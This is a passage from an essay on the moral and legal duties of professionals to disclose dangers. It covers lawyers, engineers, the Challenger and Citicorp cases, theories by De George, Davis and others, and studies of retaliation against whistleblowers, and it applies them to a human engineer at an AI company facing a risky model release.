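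The defense lawyers' silence might have killed Spaulding, while speaking up risked only a more expensive settlement. They knew exactly who was in danger, no one on his side knew, and a surgeon could treat him. Today, Rule 1.6(b) would allow a lawyer to warn him, and Illinois would require it if death or serious injury was reasonably certain. The defense lawyers could also have asked their clients for permission to tell him, but apparently did not.

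The case of Alton Logan is harder. In 1982 two Chicago public defenders, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, represented Andrew Wilson, who was charged with murdering two police officers. Wilson told them that he had also shot and killed a security guard at a McDonald's, a crime for which the police had arrested Logan. The lawyers wrote what they knew in an affidavit, locked it in a metal box, and got Wilson's permission to reveal it after he died. They had decided to speak up if Logan was sentenced to death, but he was sentenced to life in prison. They came forward after Wilson died in November 2007, and Logan left prison in 2008, after 26 years.

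Logan was identifiable, his harm was certain, and it continued every day. The lawyers stayed silent because life in prison did not count as death or bodily harm, and because disclosure would have exposed their own client to another murder charge. They could also say that Wilson would have told them nothing without the promise, which is the objection from future trust. But that trust did not help Logan, who spent 26 years in prison. A rule that allows a lawyer to save a stranger from a crippling injury, but not from life in prison, is hard to defend. Massachusetts now lets lawyers disclose to prevent a wrongful execution or imprisonment, but does not require it. A lawyer who did so would still betray a client who had trusted him with his life.

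### Engineers

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. If an engineer's judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 raised their objections only with their employer and client. The code also requires engineers to keep clients' information confidential, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires disclosure.

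The society's Board of Ethical Review applied these rules in Case 89-7. An engineer inspected a sixty-year-old apartment building that the owner wanted to sell as it stood, and agreed to keep his report confidential. He found the structure sound, but the owner told him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated building codes. The engineer warned the owner that the violations could injure the tenants. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his report and told nobody else. The Board held that he should have reported the violations to the public authorities.

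In Case 90-5, tenants were suing their landlord over defects that made the building unpleasant to live in. The landlord's lawyer hired an engineer, who found structural faults he believed were an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because it was part of the lawsuit, and he did. The Board held that the engineer had a duty to inform the tenants and the authorities.

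The engineer was in much the same position as Egdell and Smith. Each was hired by a lawyer to help one side and found a danger that the lawyer wanted to keep quiet. The courts said that the psychiatrists could speak, whereas the Board said that the engineer had to. One reason for the difference is that W and Jones had more to lose than the landlord. They risked years of detention because of a prediction about their behaviour, while he risked the price of repairs he probably ought to make anyway. Other people can also check an engineer's finding by inspecting the cracked beam.

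The Board's reasoning is still somewhat hasty. If "paramount" means that safety always comes before confidentiality, an engineer would have to report even a loose handrail. The Board didn't have to address that problem because people were living in both buildings and the dangers were serious. Its opinions also aren't law. They interpret the code for the society's members. State licensing boards have similar rules, but many American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence.

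The best-known real case is that of William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower, a 59-storey building in New York that opened in 1977. In 1978, after a student asked about the design, he recalculated the effect of winds hitting the tower diagonally. He also knew by then that the builders had bolted joints he had expected them to weld. He concluded that if a power failure shut off the device that reduced the tower's swaying, a storm of a strength expected about once every sixteen years would bring the building down.

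On that estimate, the chance of such a storm was about 0.5% in an average month but 48% over ten years. A test of imminence covering only the next few weeks would have missed the danger. LeMessurier told the insurers, Citicorp and city officials about the problem, although he expected to lose his reputation and perhaps his career. Over the following weeks, welders strengthened the joints at night while weather experts watched for storms and officials prepared an evacuation plan. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later recalculated the loads and doubted that diagonal winds were as dangerous as he had thought, but he was right to act on the best estimate he had.

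No one told the people who worked in the tower or lived near it. Public statements described the welding as a precaution and denied any danger, and a newspaper strike helped keep the matter quiet. The full story came out only in 1995, in *The New Yorker*. Critics object that thousands of people never had the chance to decide whether to stay away, and that other engineers could not learn from the mistake.

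In his defence, he told the people who could repair the tower, which the public could not have done. An announcement might also have caused panic, and the evacuation plan gave people some protection even without an announcement. These reasons justify a few weeks of silence if officials could have emptied the area in time. They do not justify telling people that they were safe, and the seventeen years of silence after the repairs protected only the reputations of those involved.

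### The thresholds compared

| Profession and rule | May or must | Trigger | Likelihood and imminence | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist, *Tarasoff* (1976) | Must protect | Danger of violence from a patient | Serious danger, which the therapist sees or should see; no time limit | Victim, police, or others who can protect her |
| Therapist, California statute | Must protect | Patient's threat of violence against an identifiable victim | Serious threat; no time limit | Victim and police |
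| Doctor, *Egdell* | May disclose | Danger to the public | Real risk, possibly years away | Responsible authorities |
| Doctor, *ABC* | Must weigh the interests and act on the result | Serious harm to someone closely connected with the case | No fixed level | Person at risk |
| Lawyer's expert, *Smith v Jones* | May disclose; duty left open | Death or serious bodily harm to an identifiable person or group | Clear and imminent, loosely understood | Police and prosecutors |
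| Lawyer, Model Rule 1.6(b) | May disclose | Death or substantial bodily harm | Reasonably certain, but can come later | Not specified |
| Lawyer, Illinois | Must disclose | Same as the Model Rule | Same as the Model Rule | Not specified |
| Engineer, NSPE code | Must notify | Overruled judgement that endangers life or property | No stated level | Employer or client, and the appropriate authority |

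### How an AI researcher's position compares

If the engineer at the AI company were a Californian therapist, she might have no duty, because nobody can name the people who would be hurt by a model that breaks into networks. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened any particular child.

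One reason for such a limit is that a general warning may do little good, since parents can't keep their children indoors indefinitely. This reason is weaker when someone can remove the danger at its source. The water authority can close a poisoned well without knowing who would have drunk from it, and an AI company can hold back a model without knowing which hospital's network an attacker would have chosen. Likewise, the engineer in Case 89-7 did not need to know which tenant a faulty wire would electrocute. In this respect, an AI engineer who can't identify a victim is much closer to a structural engineer than to a therapist.

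The requirement that harm be imminent is also less of an obstacle than it looks. The law requires imminence mainly because a distant danger leaves time to try something that does not break confidence, but that time can run out long before the harm occurs. In *Egdell*, W might not have hurt anyone for years, but the officials responsible for him could have moved him towards release much sooner. If the AI company plans to release its model on Friday and can't recall it afterwards, the engineer has only until Friday to act, even if nobody misuses the model until the following spring. If the release is six months away, the engineer can probably still try other steps before going outside the company.

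She will find it harder than the structural engineers did to estimate the likelihood of harm. A building inspector can compare wiring with a code, and LeMessurier could calculate loads and look up the frequency of storms. She can show that the model broke into test networks, but not what strangers will do with it. That puts her closer to a psychiatrist, and she should remember how often the psychiatrists' predictions were wrong. Her test results are still better evidence than a suspicion that someone might misuse the model, because other people can repeat the tests.

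She may have no recognised body to report to. Therapists can call the police, and the engineer in Case 89-7 could call the building department, which had inspectors and could order repairs. An office that accepts reports about AI models is less useful if it lacks the staff to check them or the power to delay a release. Who receives the report also affects how much evidence she needs. *Egdell* allowed disclosure on a real risk because the report went to people who could assess it and keep it confidential. If no such body exists and she has to go to a newspaper, she needs stronger evidence, because a mistake would do more harm and attackers would read the story too.

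AI researchers don't need a licence. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, comes close to the engineers' rule. Under it, members are expected to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. Members may also disclose confidential information to appropriate authorities when it is evidence of a violation of the law or the code. But the code binds only members, and a researcher can leave the society and keep her job. The lack of a licence doesn't reduce the danger or her ability to prevent it, so it doesn't remove a moral duty she would otherwise have. It does leave her with less support when she objects, because she can't tell her managers, as a licensed engineer can, that she will lose her licence if she keeps quiet.

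## From a permission to report to a duty to report

The American engineers' code requires its members to notify someone when their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life. Most employees have no such code, so philosophers have tried to work out when any employee may report a danger to someone outside her organisation, and when she must. They disagree about both the source and the conditions of such a duty. A duty of rescue can fall on anyone who knows of the danger, whereas a duty not to take part in wrongdoing falls on the people whose work contributes to it, and others who know may have no duty to report.

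### De George's five conditions

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown leaks, and changes costing a few dollars per car would have reduced the danger. Ford did not improve the design until a federal standard required it for the 1977 models. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million older cars, and in 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide in the deaths of three young women.

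Richard De George asked in 1981 whether Ford's engineers should have gone public, and concluded that they had no duty to. Engineers must do their work well and tell management about safety problems, but he did not think they had to insist that managers accept their standards. He then offered a rule of thumb for workers in large companies, which Lee reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

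1. the harm that the product will do is serious and considerable;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels within the company, including the board of directors.

A worker has a moral obligation to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. he has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
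5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

This is a duty of rescue that the worker owes to the people the product may hurt. De George later widened the first condition. In the version The Ethics Centre gives, the harm can come from a firm's policies as well as its products, and can affect employees as well as the public.

Only the duty to report requires evidence, but permission should require some too. Read strictly, the first three conditions would let a worker accuse his company in the newspapers on a hunch, as long as the hunch was right and he had already gone to the board. But a worker with only a hunch can't know that he is right, and he has probably promised to keep quiet.

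The fifth condition is the weakest part of De George's account of the duty. Hardly anyone can have strong evidence that publicity will make a company change its decision. The driver below the cracked dam ought to turn back for five thousand people even if he thinks there is only a 10% chance that the keeper will believe him. The required chance of success should depend on how many people are in danger and how much the person reporting stands to lose. De George moved towards this view in his textbook, where he wrote that the chance of success must be worth the risk.

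Hoffman and Schwartz (2015), in *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, reconsidered De George's conditions in light of audit committees and legal protection, neither of which would have been much help to an engineer at Ford in 1970. Both are reasons to relax the conditions. An audit committee consists of directors who do not manage the company, so an employee who can write to it directly should not have to go through every manager first. Effective legal protection reduces what she stands to lose by reporting, so she needs less assurance of success before she ought to take the risk.

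### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each rocket, and in July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that a failed seal could kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch, he and his colleagues advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and, at about 11 p.m. Florida time, recommended the launch. *Challenger* took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

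Boisjoly met De George's first two conditions that night, but he could not have met the third, because nobody could have assembled and persuaded Thiokol's board in twelve hours. Taken literally, the rule did not even permit him to tell anyone outside the company, which can't be right, because a channel too slow to prevent the harm is not really available. If the third condition makes an exception for such channels, he was free to report outside the company.

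It is less clear whether Boisjoly had a duty to report. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster compared all the earlier flights and found that heat had damaged seals on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Those figures would have worried any impartial observer. But the engineers had not presented them this way during the teleconference, so Boisjoly met the fourth condition only if he can be said to have had evidence that nobody had yet assembled.

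A telephone call to the senior officials in charge of the launch might have stopped it overnight, which a newspaper could hardly have done. The commission found that these officials did not know Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Boisjoly could not know that the officials were unaware. He had just put his case to his own company and to NASA's managers, and could reasonably suppose that they would pass it on, so it would be harsh to say that he failed in a duty. But the case reveals a gap in De George's conditions, which concern going public, whereas the best hope that night was a private call to someone higher up in NASA.

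### Complicity instead of rescue

Boisjoly did speak outside his company a few weeks later, when he testified to the commission. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) used that testimony to test a new theory, which he offered in place of what he called the standard theory, essentially De George's. He found three paradoxes in the standard theory, by which he meant inconsistencies between it and what we know about whistleblowers.

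The paradox of burden is that the standard theory implies most whistleblowers had no duty to report, although many of them believed they did. The theory treats a whistleblower like a passer-by who can help a stranger and has to accept only a modest sacrifice to do so, but whistleblowers often lose much more.

According to the paradox of missing harm, whistleblowers often reveal wrongs that have injured nobody, at least not physically. For example, an auditor may expose false accounts before anyone has lost money because of them.

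The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report. Boisjoly's testimony is a classic case of whistleblowing, yet it came too late to save the crew and so could not meet the fifth condition.

None of these objections refutes the standard theory. De George can say that people who gave up their careers did more than they had to, even if they felt obliged to. He can count fraud as a serious harm because it exposes people to losses they never agreed to risk. As for failure, the testimony could still protect later crews, and NASA redesigned the joint before the shuttle flew again in 1988. The paradox of burden is the hardest to dismiss, since it seems wrong to ask no more of an engineer who helped build a dangerous rocket than of someone who happened to hear about it.

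Davis explained the difference by complicity, meaning responsibility for a wrong through having contributed to it. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who acts for the public, when:

1. she knows it through her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
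4. she believes that her work will contribute, more or less directly, to the wrong if she does not publicly reveal what she knows;
5. she is justified in both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

These conditions can be met even when no one is physically harmed and reporting has no prospect of success. She needs good grounds for her belief, but she doesn't have to persuade an impartial observer. The conditions include no separate rule about internal channels, but if telling her manager would end the wrongdoing, her public silence would not contribute to it. Because the duty is a duty not to do wrong, which she owes to the people the organisation is wronging, losing her job excuses her less easily than it would excuse a bystander. *Obligatory Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) discusses a similar complicity-based obligation for civil servants who know of wrongdoing by their government.

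Davis's theory fits Boisjoly's testimony if the relevant wrong took place after the explosion. Boisjoly was working on his company's investigation of the disaster. If the company was giving the commission a misleading account, his silence would have helped make that account believable.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. An engineer can stop contributing by resigning, which may clear her conscience but leaves the public in as much danger as before. Davis also limits whistleblowing to people who are still inside the firm, as the online business encyclopedia CIO Wiki notes. Someone who designed a faulty part and then left would have no duty under his theory, even if the part was still in use and could kill people. A more plausible condition would count her past work for as long as its results can hurt someone.

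### A cleaner and an engineer find the same document

Someone at a company that makes gas boilers leaves a test report on a printer overnight. According to the report, a valve can fail and fill a house with carbon monoxide. A director has written on it that the company will sell the remaining stock anyway. The next morning a cleaner reads the report, and so does the engineer who designed the valve and is now fitting it to the next model.

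If the duty to report is a duty of rescue, the engineer and the cleaner are in much the same position. Both know that families may die, and both can call the safety regulator. The engineer's report would be more useful because she can explain the tests, but if she does nothing, the cleaner has to call.

On Davis's theory, the engineer has a duty to report and the cleaner probably has none, because emptying a company's bins contributes very little to the sale of its boilers. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) similarly argues that people who contribute to corruption in different roles have different degrees of responsibility for it. But suppose only the cleaner is willing to report the danger. It would be absurd to tell her that she may let the families die because she only cleans the offices, so complicity can't be the only source of a duty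 to report.

Suppose a colleague is going to report the valve this afternoon, and both women have good reason to trust him. The cleaner may leave it to him, because a duty of rescue lapses when someone else will report in time to protect the families. His report doesn't release the engineer from the duty not to be complicit. That duty is meant to keep her from taking part in the wrong, and she is still fitting the valve to the next model. If the regulator takes three weeks to act, she can't just carry on with her work in the meantime.

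The colleague's report can still change what she has to do. If the regulator stops all sales that evening, the company is no longer doing the wrong that made her complicit, and she need not send a second copy of the document. But she designed the valve, and she may know that it is also in ten thousand boilers already in people's homes. If the test report doesn't mention them, her colleague won't either, and she may still have to report them herself.

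### Duties that come with a position

The boiler company's safety officer has also read the report. He did not design the valve and does not sell boilers, so he has contributed little to the danger. But he has a much stronger duty to act than the cleaner, because dealing with such dangers is his job.

The business ethicist George Brenkert's principle of positional responsibility, proposed in 2010, helps explain the duty to report. Under this principle, people must report a significant wrong to someone who might prevent or correct it if their circumstances give them special knowledge of it, they have a privileged relationship with the wrongdoer, and others are not trying to put it right. The principle is close to the Kew Gardens principle, and like a duty of rescue, the duty lapses when someone else takes the matter on. The employee reports to whoever can correct the wrong, but presumably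 owes the report to the people the wrong affects.

Brenkert thought that this duty was pro tanto, and that a person must also ask what her integrity requires, given her other values and commitments. This appeal to integrity is the weakest part of his account. It adds little if integrity only means weighing the duty against other duties and the burdens of reporting. If integrity means more than that, a person who has always put her career first could stay silent without compromising hers, and the people in danger would get less protection because of her character.

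Ceva and Bocchiola give position a larger role in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018). They hold that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. It becomes a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. An official receives powers for certain purposes and must be able to account for how she and her colleagues use them. A tax inspector who finds that the next office takes bribes therefore has to raise the matter, just as she would have to answer questions about her own files. She owes this to her fellow officials, and through them to the public. The duty applies even when no life is at stake, and reporting is an ordinary part of her work rather than a last step. Their *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* describes whistleblowing as a way for an institution to examine and correct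 itself.

Henschke, in *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?*, a review that covers their book, points out that whistleblowers usually sacrifice a lot and may change little. Making reporting a duty within an organisation partly addresses both problems, because an organisation that requires its staff to report must also protect them and deal with what they report. But this assumes that the organisation is fairly healthy. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* objects that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people lower in a hierarchy have less power to counteract unjust practices. A junior clerk in a corrupt tax office can hardly have the same duty as its head.

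Their argument is also harder to apply to a business. The tax inspector exercises powers on behalf of the public, whereas the chemist at the solvent company is a private employee. Her company could require staff to report hazards, but if it later dropped that rule, the people drinking from the poisoned wells would still have the same claim to a warning.

### Reporting a government to its citizens

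In *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, Delmas (2014) defends a pro tanto duty to report that citizens have whether or not they hold an office. This duty is narrower than governments usually claim. The conduct must be harmful or wrong in itself, so Americans before the Civil War had no duty to report people who helped slaves to escape, although helping them was a federal crime. The authorities must also be able and willing to hold wrongdoers to account. Delmas thinks that citizens have no duty to report to authorities like those in the segregated American South, who could have prosecuted white people for attacking Black people but systematically failed to do so. Duff and Marshall (2024), in *Reporting Crimes and Arresting Criminals*, also defend a civic responsibility to report crime, but they describe an idealised democratic republic in which citizens share the law as their own.

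Delmas argues that citizens owe the public a report of the government's own wrongdoing when the authorities are unreliable, even if reporting is risky or illegal. She does not extend this argument to corporate corruption. She also thinks that ordinary people need not risk their lives to report a crime, and that the burden on the person reporting can override the duty.

Her standard of success differs from De George's. A report to the authorities fails if they do nothing about the wrong, but informing the public can be worthwhile even if the wrong continues, because citizens need to know what their government does if they are to govern themselves. If she is right, De George's fifth condition does not apply to government secrets, and the paradox of failure mostly disappears in those cases.

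In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Delmas argues that an official in a democracy may leak classified information under three conditions. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The official should try lawful means first, unless there is reason to think them useless. The official must also take serious precautions against harm, such as choosing the recipients carefully and editing the documents. Meeting these conditions makes a leak permissible, not required. Delmas gives a promise of secrecy great weight, but she thinks the official may weigh other considerations against it.

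Delmas, however, puts too much trust in the official's judgement. She claims that deluded leaks pose almost no risk if the leaker meets the second and third conditions. But a careful official can misread a document, complain through every lawful channel, remove all the names, and still expose a legitimate operation. Delmas also says that when it is unclear whether the authorities are reliable, the lack of evidence is some reason to distrust them. But in secret work there may be no public evidence simply because the investigators can't publish what they do.

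### A moral duty without a law

Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, accept that there may be a moral duty, owed to the people at risk, to prevent harm by whistleblowing, but argue that legislating it is not feasible. In their view, a legal duty would have to meet three criteria and meets none of them. The law would have to specify who should know what, because otherwise prosecutors could charge, for example, everyone who had been emailed a report about a boiler. It would have to minimise the risk to whistleblowers, because otherwise an employee might face dismissal for reporting and a fine for staying silent. It would also have to deal adequately with mistaken reports, since frightened employees would pass on every rumour to protect themselves.

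*Obligations to report corruption*, a paper from the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes laws in some countries that require either citizens in general or only public officials to report corruption. U4 found hardly any data on how these laws are enforced, and no figures for how many people the authorities had investigated or punished for failing to report.

A narrow law can come much closer to meeting the three criteria than a general one, and this is the argument's weak point. American states require teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. Their laws name the professions, protect people who report in good faith, and send the reports to an agency that checks them. But a teacher who reports a parent is not usually accusing her own employer, and an employee who reports a director is much harder to protect. So the argument is good against a general duty on all employees,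 but it does not rule out a legal duty for a company's safety officer to report specified hazards to a named regulator.

### When internal reporting must come first

An employee who suspects a danger has good reasons to report it inside the organisation first. Her managers may know something that shows there is no danger. If there is one, they can often remove it faster than anyone else, and telling them does not break a promise of confidentiality. If she goes straight to a newspaper with a problem that her manager would have fixed quickly, she harms the company needlessly.

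She may skip internal reporting when these reasons do not apply. For example, they do not apply when the danger will arrive before anyone inside can respond, as on the night before the *Challenger* launch, or when a manager would use the warning to destroy the evidence, or to dismiss her and lock her out before she could tell anyone else. The boiler engineer has little to gain from reporting to the director who wrote the note, since he already knows about the valve and has made his decision, but she may still be able to go to the safety officer or the board.

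The treatment of earlier complaints also matters. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, objected to its domestic surveillance programme to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. Four years later he gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and in 2010 the government charged him under the Espionage Act. It dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Delmas thinks that Drake's experience gave Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, solid reasons not to complain internally first. Drake's case shows that complaining was dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that nobody in those offices would have listened to a later complaint.

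A good reason to bypass the company does not by itself justify going to the press, because a regulator can examine the boiler tests in confidence and order a recall. Similarly, a 2019 European Union directive protects workers who report directly to a competent authority without first reporting internally. But it generally protects public disclosure only if earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action, or if the worker reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority would not deal with the problem.

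She also does not have to finish one step before she begins the next. If the boilers leave the warehouse on Friday and the regulator needs two days to stop the shipment, she should call the regulator by Wednesday, even if the board has promised her an answer on Thursday.

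## What reporting costs and how often it helps

The boiler engineer who calls the regulator may lose her job, and the regulator may do nothing. Premise 4 fails if reporting harms her too much, and premise 2 fails if it has no real chance of helping. Philosophers tend to discuss both premises using a few famous cases, such as Boisjoly's. Psychologists and economists have studied many more people, though none of their samples quite matches the people the argument is about.

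### Who speaks up when it costs almost nothing

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave students in Amsterdam a chance to report an unethical experiment. A stern experimenter asked each student to name some fellow students. He then said that he was studying sensory deprivation, that all six people in an earlier trial had panicked, and that he and a colleague had carried on when two of them asked to stop. He wanted each student to write a message urging the people they had named to take part. The message had to use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and could not mention ill effects.

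The student had three minutes alone to think, then seven more in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a university research committee. Anyone who thought the study unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. (The study did not exist.)

Of the 149 students, 76.5% did as he asked, 14.1% refused but did not report him, and 9.4% reported him. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students. Of these, 3.6% predicted that they would obey, 31.9% that they would refuse, and 64.5% that they would report him.

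The students only had to tick a box and walk a few steps to the mailbox to report, so their silence had little to do with the burden of reporting. Low reporting rates are therefore poor evidence that reporting a wrong is too burdensome to be a duty. The predictions also bear on premise 3, because a colleague who says he would certainly speak up may well not do so.

The sample can't show much more than this, because the participants were students who met a stranger for forty minutes, with no career at stake and no colleagues to consult. The researchers found no personality differences between those who reported and the rest, but only fourteen people reported, which is too few to establish whether such differences exist.

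### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%.

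In 17 of the employee cases the whistleblower's name became public, and in 82% of those the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or losing important responsibilities. One man moved through five towns in the next ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at an electricity company, appeared on the cover of *Time*, but his co-workers shunned him and he said he would not blow the whistle again.

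The 82% figure is rough. It represents 14 cases, including a vice-president who was sentenced to prison and a chief executive who was running a different company within a year. The order of events is also unclear in some cases. An employee who sues for wrongful dismissal may have been dismissed for reporting the fraud, or the dismissal may have prompted him to report it.

Known whistleblowers are not a random sample of people who report. Employees whose managers listened and stopped the fraud never reached the newspapers, so the sample probably exaggerates how badly an average report ends. But it also leaves out people who kept quiet because they expected to suffer. Dyck and colleagues point out that those who came forward presumably thought it worthwhile, so those who stayed silent may have had even more to lose.

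Surveys of ordinary employees give much lower figures. In 1980, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, asked them about reports of illegal or wasteful activity. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) states that 55% of reporters who had been identified said nothing happened to them as a result, and about 11% said they received credit. The Board's later *Blowing the Whistle* compares surveys from 1992 and 2010, in which about a third of identified reporters perceived threats or reprisals. A 2011 survey of American workers, described by the CFA Institute, found retaliation against 22% of those who reported.

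These surveys have the opposite weakness. The federal ones went only to current government employees, so they missed anyone an agency had driven out. Most of the wrongdoing that federal employees saw in 2010 was waste, and only 4% was danger to public health or safety. Complaining to a supervisor about a wasteful contract is also a much smaller step than publicly accusing someone of fraud. The engineer at the AI company probably faces a risk closer to the surveys' one in three or four if she tells her safety team about the model, and closer to that of the fraud cases if she goes to a newspaper under her own name. Premise 4 is therefore easier to satisfy for the early steps than for the late ones.

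### Loyalty, fairness and fear

A large study gives less support than one would expect to the idea that fear keeps people from reporting. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used the 2010 federal survey, which 42,020 employees answered. About 3,770 of them had seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act on it, and 1,312 had not reported it at all.

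The researchers compared these two groups on fourteen attitudes and circumstances. Concern for people outside the organisation was the best predictor of reporting. Each extra point on a five-point scale of this concern raised the odds of reporting by 32%, which would raise the average 57% chance to about 64%. Each extra point on a four-point scale of loyalty cut the odds by about 12%, which would lower the average chance to about 54%. Fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do in an imagined case, but not what they had done.

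This does not show that people ignore the burdens. Some of the questions used to measure loyalty asked about damaging relations with co-workers and seeming disloyal, which are also burdens of reporting. Employees who cared more about anonymity and protection were also less likely to have reported. People answered after the event, so those who had reported may have come to see themselves as more public-spirited. The researchers found a similar pattern among 150 online workers who did not know the survey was about whistleblowing. This adds little, because these workers only predicted what they would do, and the students in Amsterdam predicted their own behaviour badly.

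Some experimental evidence suggests that loyalty affects whether people report. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) linked willingness to report to valuing fairness over loyalty in five studies. In one, prompting people to put fairness first increased actual reports in an online marketplace. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that loyalty can also favour reporting, since an employee may feel loyal to a wider group than her own team.

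An engineer who hesitates should therefore ask herself why. If she would lose her home by reporting, she may have an excuse under premise 4. If she mainly dreads letting her team down, her reason is loyalty, which matters much less than a stranger's life.

### Whether reports prevent harm

In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) call whistleblower protections extremely effective. Their guide comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports worried insiders and campaigns for stronger laws. They cite figures that whistleblowing uncovers 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits.

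Such figures show that insiders are important in detecting fraud, but not how often their reports succeed. If insiders exposed 40 of 100 known frauds, they may have made 50 reports or 5,000. The fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues collected don't show the success rate either, because they include only reports that worked. Even when a report exposes a fraud, the money has often gone by then, whereas a warning about an AI model has to arrive before the release to prevent harm.

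None of these studies measures the chance that a report prevents harm, so they can't provide the strong evidence of success that De George's fifth condition requires. The engineer has to judge from her own case whether the people she tells can check her results and have the power and time to delay the release.

The prospects for reporting harm at AI companies may be poor. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes the Initiative's survey of employees at leading AI companies. No respondent was confident that regulators would understand their concerns and act on them. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

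Labenz has given money to the Initiative, and people who answer its questions are probably more worried than their colleagues. The respondents all agreed on the question about regulators, which also suggests a small or like-minded group. Even so, the answers may partly explain why insiders stay silent. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that federal employees are more likely to tell management about a problem if they believe management wants to know and will deal with it.

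### What an AI company employee may lose

Much of an AI researcher's pay is equity (shares or rights to shares), which companies usually hand over in instalments over several years. Someone who loses her job generally loses the instalments she has not yet received. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity.

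Many of these employees are also foreigners whose right to live in the United States depends on their employer. If such an engineer is dismissed, they may have to leave the country before any court has decided whether the dismissal was lawful.

The job market is also small. Labenz guesses that a few hundred people, or perhaps a few thousand, are in a position to notice the most serious dangers. Few employers do this work, so a reputation for disclosing secrets could keep someone from being hired by any of them. Labenz was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4, and he says the company dropped him from the project after he took his concerns about its safety testing to the board.

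Some of these losses are better excuses than others. An engineer with savings and other well-paid work open to her can bear forfeiting $300,000 in shares more easily than the van driver can bear losing a year's wages, even though her loss is larger. And a company shouldn't be able to remove its staff's duty to warn by paying them in shares, just as it shouldn't be able to do so by writing a large penalty into their contracts. Having to leave the country is more serious, because her partner may lose a job and her children may have to leave their school, and money can't fully make up for that. It might excuse her from going outside the company to report a vague danger, but probably not a likely catastrophe.

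### How other people can lower the burden

The engineer's expected loss is roughly the chance that her employer identifies her, times the chance that it then retaliates, times the amount she would lose from retaliation, times the share of that amount that nobody compensates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that she stands to lose $600,000. If she reports under her own name, has a 60% chance of retaliation and gets no compensation, her expected loss is $360,000. If an anonymous channel cuts the chance of identification to 30%, and compensation would cover half of any loss, her expected loss falls to $54,000. She would still have an 18% chance of losing $300,000, which may matter more than the average to someone with no savings.

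The Initiative offers some of this help. It puts insiders in touch with counsellors and pro bono lawyers, and can sometimes find money for legal costs. Its Third Opinion service lets them question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information or where they work. This can also help with premise 1, because about half of the people in the Initiative's survey doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. However, a question precise enough to get a useful answer may give away the secret.

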